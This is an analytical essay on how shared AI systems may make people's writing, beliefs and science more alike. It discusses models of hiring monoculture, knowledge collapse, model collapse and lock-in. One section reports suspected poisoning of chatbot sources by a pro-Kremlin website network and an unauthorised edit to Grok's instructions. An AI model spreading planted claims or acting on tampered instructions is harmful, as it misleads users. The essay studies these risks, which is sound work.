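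Others expect culture to stay varied. According to 刘, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, thinks that globalization has reduced some kinds of variety, such as the number of languages, but that new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. 刘 adds that people want to be distinctive, especially when they worry that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. More and more of them, 刘 writes, now avoid words and sentence patterns typical of AI.

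This kind of resistance works best against what people can recognize. A writer can learn to spot a chatbot's favorite phrases, but most people in the social media experiment did not notice that their assistant was arguing for one side. Someone could remove all of those phrases from a chatbot's draft and still keep its argument. Avoiding an AI style may therefore keep people's wording varied without doing much to keep their beliefs varied.

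A mathematical model suggests what the dispute over wording depends on. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, represent each writer's style by how often the writer uses various words and constructions. Over time, each writer settles on a mixture:

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the AI system's style

Here λ measures the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer would prefer to open 10% of paragraphs with a question, another would prefer 50%, and the AI system does it in 30%. If λ is 0.5, the writers settle at 20% and 40%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20 and then stays there. It disappears only if λ is 1, when their own preferences no longer count. If the developer retrains the system on what the writers produce, both writers may shift, but the gap remains 20 points as long as λ stays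 at 0.5 for both.

The writers may still conform more than is good for everyone. Each one gains from sounding clear and fluent, but the loss of variety also harms other people. Thejaswi and colleagues find that a system that adapts to each writer can preserve more variety, because it becomes more like the writer as the writer becomes more like it.

In this model, the gap lasts only because the writers' preferred styles never change. Acerbi's optimism fits that assumption, since people who value being distinctive will keep returning to their own way of writing. If Sourati is right that people come to see the common style as more credible, their preferences will move toward it and the gap will keep shrinking.

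## What does a group lose when its members consult the same source?

If AI makes people's beliefs more alike, those people may still be better off, because their shared source could be more accurate than the ones it replaced. Even then, the group as a whole can do worse if its members compete for the same things or stop testing alternatives too early.

### Two employers and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each have one job to fill and choose from the same applicants. Each employer can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The evaluators make their mistakes independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both employers the same ranking. The employers then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still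 available.

One way to model errors in a ranking, the Mallows model, is easy to work through with three applicants. It makes the probability of each ranking proportional to:

φ^(−d)

Here d is the number of pairs of applicants in the wrong order, and φ is the accuracy of the evaluator or algorithm making the ranking. Suppose the three applicants would be worth $2,000, $1,000 and $0 a week to either employer, and φ is 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%.

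| Who uses the algorithm | Average weekly value to each employer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1,241 | $2,483 |
| One employer | $1,282 with it, $1,227 without it | $2,509 |
| Both | $1,239 | $2,478 |

Each employer earns more by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. The algorithm brings in $1,282 instead of $1,241 if the other relies on an evaluator, and $1,239 instead of $1,227 if the other also uses the algorithm. Both employers therefore adopt it and earn $1,239 each, slightly less than the $1,241 each would have earned if neither had.

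The reason is that a mistake by the algorithm now affects both employers. If it ranks the best applicant last, neither hires that person. The algorithm causes both employers to miss the best applicant 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% for two separate evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the situation to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its first choice, the committee can take the second name on its list or meet the next day and rank the remaining applicants again. In many models of ranking errors, the committee does better if it meets again.

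They prove that this kind of loss can occur if two conditions hold:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each ranking is still better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking.
- The employer that hires second does better if the employer that hires first used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is some higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which both employers adopt the algorithm and the total falls. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but in another standard model sharing a ranking makes no difference. Sharing a much better algorithm also doesn't lower the total. In the example, the paradox occurs only if the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. At 2.3, the employers would get a total of $2,499 by sharing it, more than they would get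 from separate evaluators.

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were mostly small. In one example with two employers, the total fell by about 4%, and in one with three employers, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that if employers choose their sources of advice in their own interest, the total is at least half of the best achievable, however many employers and sources there are. The proof assumes that no applicant has negative value and that every source is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. Without the second assumption, the loss has no limit.

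### From jobs to beliefs

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars fear. (Raghavan also worked on the model of the two employers.) They are least persuaded by the objection that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that an interview usually does an applicant little good unless it leads to a job.

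A shared algorithm could still exclude a whole ethnic group by ranking everyone in it at the bottom. But separate algorithms can also exclude a group, even if none ranks its members last, because an applicant whom every employer ranks second may never get an offer. Hedden and Raghavan therefore think the risk to any group depends on what we know about the algorithms' biases.

They reach mixed conclusions about agency, meaning people's power to improve their own prospects. When employers judge applicants separately, someone who fails at one can improve and try another, but people with more money can make more applications. When employers share one algorithm, applicants all have the same target, which may encourage them to learn tricks that raise their scores without making them better workers. But applicants can also learn tricks for a single employer's algorithm, and an algorithm that averages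 many assessments is harder to trick.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objections about information stronger. They describe a model by Peng and Garg in which each employer's score for an applicant contains an independent error. If very large errors are rare, adding more employers makes it almost certain that only the best applicants get jobs. If very large errors are common, hiring becomes no better than chance, because a weak applicant needs only one greatly inflated score. A single algorithm could also use the information in all these scores by combining them. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 applicants, employers who shared an average of everyone's scores made the best hires. Employers with separate scores did almost as well, and those who shared a single unaveraged score did worst.

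Only some of these arguments apply to beliefs. The two employers lose because they can't both hire the same person, but any number of patients can believe the same correct diagnosis. If a shared chatbot is more accurate than their previous sources, each patient gains without taking anything from the others. The loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan found therefore matters mainly where people compete or divide work, as research groups do when they choose projects.

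The best defense of monoculture in hiring also fails for beliefs. Employers who share a ranking still have to hire people further down the list, because the top applicant can take only one job. But everyone can accept the same explanation of an illness, so no one has to consider the second most popular one. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about film awards, where every jury could honor the same actor.

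They also argue that competition limits the damage in hiring, since an employer who finds good applicants that the shared algorithm overlooked keeps the benefit. But when someone spends a month of their own time checking a common belief, most of the benefit goes to other people. Scientists and journalists can earn a reputation by checking such beliefs, though most people have little reason to try.

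### Settling too early

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection may be that people who share a source explore too little. The classic version of this idea comes from *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007), which uses computer simulations of scientists learning from their own and one another's results. In some settings, the community was more reliable but slower to reach a conclusion when its members knew less about their colleagues' results.

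Suppose three doctors are testing a new treatment that cures 60% of patients. They know the old treatment cures 50%, but don't yet know that the new one is better. Each doctor tries the new treatment on ten patients and stops using it if it has cured fewer than half of the patients whose results that doctor has seen.

If the three doctors share all their results, they all judge the treatment by the same 30 patients. There is a 9.7% chance that fewer than 15 recover, in which case all three doctors give up the better treatment and nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. If each doctor knows only the results of their own ten patients, each has a 16.6% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only 0.5%. At least one doctor almost always continues, and can later show the others that the treatment works.

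But if the doctors in this example don't share results, there is a 42% chance that at least one of them goes back to the worse treatment, and patients suffer until someone corrects the mistake. The doctors benefit from separation only if they eventually compare results.

Critics of Zollman's model argue that the benefit of limited communication appears only for some parameter settings, and that telling scientists to communicate less is generally bad advice. The result in the doctors example also depends on the numbers chosen. If each doctor treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that sharing would lead all three to give up the treatment would be well under 0.1%, while each doctor working alone would still have a 1.7% chance of giving up. Sharing would then be better for patients from the start. Limited communication helps most when the options are hard to tell apart and evidence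 is scarce.

A community can also keep exploring without reducing communication. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many factors help groups solve problems in the same way, by maintaining a variety of solutions until the group reaches a consensus. These factors include sparse communication, but also people's reluctance to change their minds and errors in passing on ideas.

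Hedden and Raghavan applied the same reasoning to shared algorithms. They simulated 1,000 people who each chose between two options and always took the one with the better average result so far. When everyone saw all earlier results, the whole population's evidence was more likely to point to the wrong option than when separate groups saw only their own results. They also proved that this is true in general if the process goes on long enough. But a small amount of random choice, or a few people who like taking risks, can provide enough exploration. Large platforms such as Google also experiment by showing some results they do not currently rate highest.

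### Scientists with the same AI adviser

An AI system that passes the leading group's methods to everyone could connect a scientific community in much the same way as shared results do. Two simulation studies tested this using an NK landscape, a model in which each research strategy consists of N yes/no decisions and the value of each decision depends on K others. Because of these connections, a researcher who changes one decision at a time can get stuck. Suppose a laboratory must choose a drug's form and dose:

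| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Pill | 60 | 40 |
| Injection | 50 | 100 |

A laboratory that starts with a low-dose pill scores 60, and either change alone lowers its score. It would have to make both at once to reach 100.

In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025), O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated 100 researchers who each made 20 decisions, with K set at 5. In each round, a researcher could copy a more successful colleague, try changing one decision, or ask an AI system about four of the 20. A uniform AI recommended the choices that one of the most successful researchers had made on those four. A personalized AI tried all 16 combinations of the four and recommended the one that worked best with the researcher's other 16 decisions.

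In the simulation, researchers' strategies became similar sooner with the uniform AI, and the community settled on a worse solution. When researchers consulted the AI instead of experimenting, their community always did worse than one without AI. Late in the simulation, the AI's advice seldom fit a researcher's other decisions, so researchers rejected it and wasted the round.

The personalized AI gave the best results when researchers consulted it at about a quarter of their opportunities. When they consulted it at three-quarters, they finished behind the community without AI. At this higher rate, a mixed community did best. Only half of its researchers had the personalized AI, and they made rapid early progress while the other half kept exploring.

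*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, by three of the same researchers, studies the uniform AI further. This time the AI covered ten of the 20 decisions and relayed the choices of the most successful simulated researcher. It reduced the diversity of strategies by an average of 25% over the simulation, measured by how many decisions pairs of simulated researchers differed on.

When the AI's ten decisions were largely separable from the rest, moderate use of the AI improved the final result, because a good choice for one researcher was good for nearly everyone. If they were closely connected to the rest, the AI made little difference or, with heavy use, made the result worse. The AI was also more likely to harm more capable communities. A community kept some of the AI's early benefits when each researcher could explore only five decisions without help, but the early gains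 often turned into losses when each could explore 15.

The study then tested two remedies. The first was to pass on the choices of a researcher picked at random from the top tenth, instead of those of the best researcher. This helped only when the AI's decisions were largely separable, since a random successful strategy is no more likely than the best one to suit a particular researcher. The second was to recommend the single change that would most improve each researcher's own strategy. This personalized advice helped across a much wider range of problems, and at low rates of use it preserved diversity or slightly increased it. It helped more when researchers directed their own experiments toward decisions the AI did not cover.

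Personalization probably works better in the simulations than it would in practice. The AI has each researcher's full strategy and the exact benefit of any change, although making the AI less accurate did not alter the overall pattern. The simulated researchers also have no prejudices for a personalized system to reinforce. But they recognize and reject bad advice immediately, so they lose only one round to it. A real laboratory might follow bad advice for years, so both kinds of AI could do more damage in practice than they do in the simulations.

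### Which questions scientists ask

The simulated researchers all face the same 20 decisions, but AI may also change which questions scientists ask. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that this could produce both a monoculture of knowing and a monoculture of knowers.

Their example of a shift toward a monoculture of knowing, in which everyone uses similar methods, predates current AI. As online studies became popular in social science, researchers increasingly asked people to describe their own behavior instead of observing it, because questionnaires are easy to run online. Scientists who use AI may come to believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test.

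Using language models to replace human participants or to judge papers and grant applications, as some researchers have proposed, could create a monoculture of knowers, in which everyone shares one standpoint. Scientists might then assume that the model has no standpoint, or that it represents everyone's, when it reflects its training data and its developers. Adding a second AI system would do little about either problem if it were suited to the same questions and built by similar people.

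Messeri and Crockett describe risks but do not measure them. The largest measurement comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognize research that used AI identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75%, and experts who checked a sample found its classifications fairly accurate.

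To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to represent each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew many random batches of papers that used AI, and many of papers that didn't, and measured how widely each batch was spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

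Papers that cited the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI study. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on a popular topic without building on each other's work. The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity and funding did not. This fits the idea of a monoculture of knowing.

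Individual scientists have good reason to keep using AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Like the two employers, they may each gain from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

However, the study compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, rather than science with AI and science without it. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might cover fewer topics than papers in general. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they could be less varied as a group and still add new topics to science as a whole. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. Most of their data predate chatbots, so the study is better evidence about tools that need a lot of data than about scientists who consult the same adviser.

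*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favorable results. Research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and was cited more, although the benefits depended on how researchers used AI. Both findings can be true, because papers written with AI may each be more original than a typical paper in their field and still cover fewer topics as a group than the same number of other papers.

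### What a group gains from a common source

The simplest argument for everyone using the same source is that it may be more accurate. Suppose a town's residents use eleven independent chatbots, each right 80% of the time, and then all switch to one that is right 95% of the time. Someone who asks one chatbot a question now has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer instead of 20%. The town loses the warning that disagreement provided, but that warning helped only people who compared answers. If residents regularly compared all eleven old chatbots, they could get the right answer almost 99% of the time by going with the majority. If they nearly always asked just one, the switch is a clear improvement for most of them.

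A common source also gives people a shared set of facts. Council members who agree on how high the river rose in past floods can spend their meeting on whether a barrier is worth the money. Sharing a source makes coordination easier too. Messeri and Crockett, despite their concern about quantitative methods, note that numbers can be carried between settings, combined and compared, which general scientific knowledge requires. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping research may help scientists replicate findings and turn them into practical solutions sooner. In the simulations, a uniform AI helped most when it led researchers to adopt the same sound methods for a part of the work that they could treat separately.

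Uniformity can benefit the people a system judges as well as those who use it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Peng and Garg's finding that a shared algorithm can make employers worse off but applicants better off on average. Hedden and Raghavan explain that an applicant who gets an offer from one employer gets offers from all of them, and so can take the job they like best. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from a single ranking. A shared source of beliefs has this advantage only if someone can tell when the source is wrong.

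Hedden and Raghavan's combined algorithm gives everyone one shared source that draws on many independent judgments. In their hiring simulations, it led to better choices over time than either separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. But someone has to keep making those judgments, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that an employer who had to consult hiring managers at every other firm would save little work by using an algorithm. Similarly, a chatbot that summarizes the findings of a thousand doctors would no longer draw on independent judgments if the doctors began to take their findings from the chatbot.

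## Could a shared error last, or be planted on purpose?

If doctors take their findings from a chatbot, and its developer trains the next version on what those doctors publish, the chatbot's mistakes enter the new training data as apparent confirmation. An error that several systems share could then outlast the models that first made it. Someone could also introduce such an error deliberately.

### How a mistake could feed itself

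Suppose several chatbots give 1911 as the opening date of the small-town bridge that opened in 1904. A user copies the date into a travel blog, another chatbot finds the blog and repeats the date, and developers later collect these texts to train new models. The new training data contains more sources for 1911 than the old data did, though nobody has checked the town's records.

Researchers have studied the steps in this loop separately, and the evidence for the later ones is weaker.

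| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Several models make the same mistake | Observed on many tests |
| People accept what a model tells them | Observed in short experiments, not over months or years |
| People and models publish the mistake | AI-written text is common online, but its role in spreading particular errors is unclear |
| Later models learn the mistake from the repetitions | Plausible for commercial chatbots; small models do pick up errors from AI-written text |
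| Each round makes the mistake harder to remove | Conjecture, supported by simulations |

Even the amount of AI-written text is uncertain. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified, but notes that this is a projection. Counting such pages would also miss articles that people write themselves using a model's answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best movies of all time and then writes the article by hand. No AI detector would flag the article, even though the list is the model's answer. People also copied one another's lists before AI, but it took more effort.

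Users can also create a small loop by giving one chatbot's answer to another for a second opinion. In UNU's *The Invisible Handshake*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that the second chatbot tends to build on the answer instead of questioning it, so the user mistakes its agreement for independent validation. The article gives no data on how often this happens.

### Cheap common knowledge and costly rare knowledge

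A population can lose knowledge even if its AI systems never state anything false. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models this with a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge near the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from near the middle, or do nothing. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples. People earn more the closer their sample moves public knowledge to the true curve, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer.

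Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half the price. People didn't fully correct the problem because they relied on past rounds to judge the value of each kind of sample. The faster they updated those judgments, the less knowledge they lost.

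The size of the effect depends on how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, AI samples never fall more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which excludes over 40% of the true curve. When Peterson widened the limit to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Real models probably vary in how much they leave out, since GPT-5 came much closer than most to the variety of claims in web search results.

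The prediction of collapse also assumes that each new generation mistakes what the public currently knows for everything there is to know. Without this assumption, the tails of public knowledge become thinner, but the loss does not get worse over time.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes another route to the same result. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows, but good advice from an AI system removes their reason to make the effort. In this model, according to a summary from MIT, modestly accurate AI can be beneficial overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. If general knowledge falls below a critical level, knowledge and the incentive to learn can decline together.

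*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI is available, which the researchers did not measure. It also argues that another of their assumptions, that AI cannot create general knowledge, is getting harder to defend. But even an AI system that makes discoveries may have no access to local knowledge that nobody has written down.

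### Training on AI output

Model collapse is related to knowledge collapse, but it concerns what models lose when they learn from other models' output, rather than what people know. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which models lose rare content, from a late stage, in which their output has little resemblance to the original data.

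Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare plant, and a model learns this proportion perfectly. If the next model trains on 1,000 sentences from the first, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the plant. If none does, a model trained only on those sentences cannot learn about the plant.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this. Later models were worse at predicting real text and produced some sequences that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

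Developers do not normally delete their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each round of training with adding new AI output to everything collected so far. Small language models got worse when the data were replaced, but not when the data accumulated. Training on a larger amount of purely AI-written text only slowed the decline, so accumulation did not help just by providing more data.

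They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so after n rounds the error is n times the first model's. If each round's output is instead added to the earlier data, the output from round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so it adds 1/i² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's, however many rounds follow.

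*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it proves that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and AI-written data, unless the AI-written share shrinks toward zero. Much of the conflict is over definitions. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some researchers count any loss of performance as collapse, while others require errors to grow without limit, so they disagree about whether a model that gets somewhat worse and then levels off has collapsed.

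Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare content. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a hint of this loss in their experiments. An image model trained on accumulated data still generated varied faces but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The two papers are not independent, because Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both.

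Variety among models may slow the decline. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled the copies' output and divided it among them as the next training data. A single model did best at first because it had the most text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. Groups of four had the best average performance over ten rounds. The models had at most about 350 million adjustable numbers, so it is uncertain whether commercial systems would show the same pattern.

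None of these remedies removes an error already in the original text. If most old web pages wrongly give 1911 as the bridge's opening date, a developer who preserves those pages also preserves the mistake.

### Facts that go out of date

A claim can also become a shared error when the world changes. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a series of small models on text about 2,000 fictional people and the cities they lived in. In one test, 40% of the people moved between one generation of models and the next, and 30% of each new training set described where they lived now. When each model started from the previous one's internal numbers, it gave an outdated city for 21% of people. Models trained only on current text did so for at most 3%. When nobody moved, building on the previous model helped, because each generation added to what the last had learned.

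Le then asks who would supply the current text. Suppose finding out a fact takes effort equal to 30% of a right answer's value, and asking a chatbot takes none. People who find out for themselves are left with 70% of the value. If the chatbot is right more than 70% of the time, asking is the better choice, so more people ask, less new information reaches the training text, and the chatbot becomes less accurate. If it is right less than 70% of the time, the reverse happens. Its accuracy therefore settles at 70%, and people are no better off than before they had it.

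Someone still has to keep finding things out. If c is the cost of doing so and u is the share of facts that change between releases, and the models copy facts perfectly, the share of training text that must come from people's own research is:

u(1 − c) / [c(1 − u)]

With c at 0.3 and u at 0.05, this is about 12%.

The conclusion that nobody gains from the chatbot assumes that everyone finds research equally hard. If some find it harder than others, those who find it hardest do benefit. Easy checking helps more. If checking an answer takes effort worth 5% of the answer's value, and users look up the fact themselves when the answer is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le has not tested these predictions with real users, who often can't tell that an answer needs checking.

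### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the feedback loop between people and AI could fix a population's beliefs in place, including false ones. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with independent errors, and tell one AI system what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats this report as new evidence, although it partly repeats what they and others have already said.

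Whether this double counting takes over depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Suppose there are 100 people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂. Confidence that one person passes to the AI returns to the group multiplied by 100λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the returned confidence shrinks each round, and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, as when both weights are 0.11, the returned confidence grows each round until new measurements no longer matter. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on exactly the right value.

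The proof does not show that the group ends up far from the truth. Its final belief is a weighted average of everyone's measurements, with the early ones counting most. If many people's early errors are independent, the average could be very close to the right value. The risk of a large error is greater if the early measurements share an error, or if the quantity later changes and people are too confident to notice.

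Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with different opinions on topics such as population decline. Another copy played a trusted authority that summarized their opinions and reported back. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. Real people would probably converge less, because the simulated people were all the same model, were told how much to trust the authority, and received no new evidence.

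For evidence from real users, they analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in people's messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in their main measure turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

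These results fit the hypothesis but are far from showing lock-in. The messages record what people asked about, not what they believed, and a person can ask about fewer topics without changing any opinion. Something else that changed when the models did may also explain the results. Nor can the data show that an updated model had learned its views from earlier users, the part of the loop that distinguishes lock-in from ordinary influence. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments.

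### Recovering from a wrong consensus

A group that has settled on a mistake may return to it even after someone corrects a few members. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) studies this with 16 copies of a yes/no record, 14 of them wrong. In an ordinary update, a language model reads three copies chosen at random and overwrites another random copy with its estimate of the correct value. A check instead overwrites a random copy with the value from the original source.

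If the model always follows the majority of the three copies, and a share x of all copies is wrong, the probability that it writes a wrong value is:

3x² − 2x³

When 87.5% of the copies are wrong, this probability is 96%, so the error reinforces itself. When 25% are wrong, it is 16%, and the record tends to correct itself. The tipping point is 50%. Nine checks in a row bring the expected share of wrong copies down to 49%, but the record then recovers only 52% of the time, because chance can easily push the share back above 50%. Recovering 95% of the time takes 23 checks. Many of those checks are of copies that are already correct, so a system that never checked the same copy twice would need at most 16. A system that could read the source once and correct every copy would need only one check.

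Gupta then tested whether the timing of checks matters. Each run had 128 updates, 12 of which were checks, and the table shows the average share of copies that were wrong at the end.

| | Checks first | Checks spread out | Checks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | 29.8% | 69.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.7% | 59.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.4% | 42.4% | 30.6% |

In the mathematical model, early checks work best because they push the record past the tipping point, and later updates then move it the rest of the way. The results for GPT-4.1 mini, which nearly always followed the majority, look similar. But the experiment did not show that timing matters for language models, because there were only 18 runs for each combination of model and timing, and none of the comparisons with spread-out checks was statistically significant.

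Late checks also look better than they are, because the runs ended before the remaining errors could spread again. With GPT-4.1 mini, 11 of the 18 runs with early checks ended with every copy correct, and six ended with every copy wrong. None of the runs with late checks ended with every copy correct. The models had no information except what came from the other copies, so a chatbot could probably recover better on a subject it knows something about than it did here.

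### Planted claims and altered instructions

Someone who wanted to spread a false claim through chatbots could try to influence a source that many chatbots use. The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the articles, which is one reason some researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems.

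In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread (The Decoder). Meduza (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. From Manchester and Bern, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. UTS (2025) reports that 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, rather than to successful manipulation.

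Both tests were small, and their percentages are not directly comparable. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread, which may include obscure claims that no reliable outlet had mentioned. The data-void explanation predicts that chatbots would do worst on those claims. Both explanations could also be true, because a propagandist could deliberately publish on topics that others neglect. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this.

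How the articles reach a chatbot also matters. If it finds them through a web search while answering, its developer can quickly solve much of the problem by excluding the sites. If a model learned the claims in training, they may persist until the developer corrects or replaces the model. A chatbot's answers alone often don't show which happened. Neither test establishes that the network changed what any model learned.

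A fault inside one company affects fewer AI systems. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization. A developer adds such instructions only to conversations with its own product, so the change did not affect ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

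Anyone who asked another chatbot the same question could have seen that something was wrong with Grok. Comparing chatbots is much less useful for catching a false claim on web pages that they all search, because they may all repeat it. Grok's fault also stood out because it appeared in conversations about other subjects. Users might have taken much longer to notice a change that affected only answers about South African politics, just as most people missed the slant in the experiments with writing assistants.

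### Settling moral questions too early

A moral mistake can't be corrected by checking an archive, as the date of a town's bridge can. *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, warns that a society with advanced AI could lock in its values for a very long time. MacAskill's argument applies even to people who are confident in their values. Earlier generations were confident too, and many of them accepted slavery, so ours has probably made serious moral mistakes that it can't yet see. He favors keeping many moral views alive and postponing irreversible decisions. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly proposes a long period of reflection before humanity commits to a particular future.

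If the best AI systems from several companies all reached the same view on, say, how much the suffering of fish matters, people might take the question as settled. Under Goldman's test, whether they should depends on whether the systems would have been less likely to agree on that view if it were wrong.

Systems trained in the usual way would probably fail this test on many moral questions. They learn from the same moral writing, and developers then reward replies that people of a particular time approve of. If someone had trained ten chatbots on the European books and pamphlets of 1700, most would probably have accepted slavery, and their agreement would have shown only what was in the text.

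Agreement would be better evidence if the systems had started from different moral traditions and moved toward a view that few of their sources held. It would be stronger still if they gave arguments that people could follow and test for contradictions. Like a readable proof, a good argument may persuade a reader no matter how many systems accept it. But moral arguments often start from disputed premises rather than from agreed axioms, as a proof does, and several systems may share a premise because they all learned it from us.

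Some philosophers deny that there are moral truths. On that view, agreement among AI systems could not be evidence of moral truth, though it might still help to identify rules that people with different values could accept. The case for delay holds either way, because people who disagree with a moral consensus are often the only ones looking for its mistakes. If a society stopped listening to them because its AI systems agreed, it would have no measurement that could reveal those mistakes instead.

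## How can independent checks be kept?

People who doubt a chatbot's answer are commonly advised to ask a model from another company. This is reasonable, but it often helps less than it seems to, because the second model may make the same mistakes or be less accurate.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests a version of this advice on 15 open-weight models from five families. It measures how often two models both accept a false claim, using five sets of claims that cover simple facts, common misconceptions, short passages and film reviews. To compare families, it uses probes, simple programs trained to judge from a model's internal numbers whether a claim is true.

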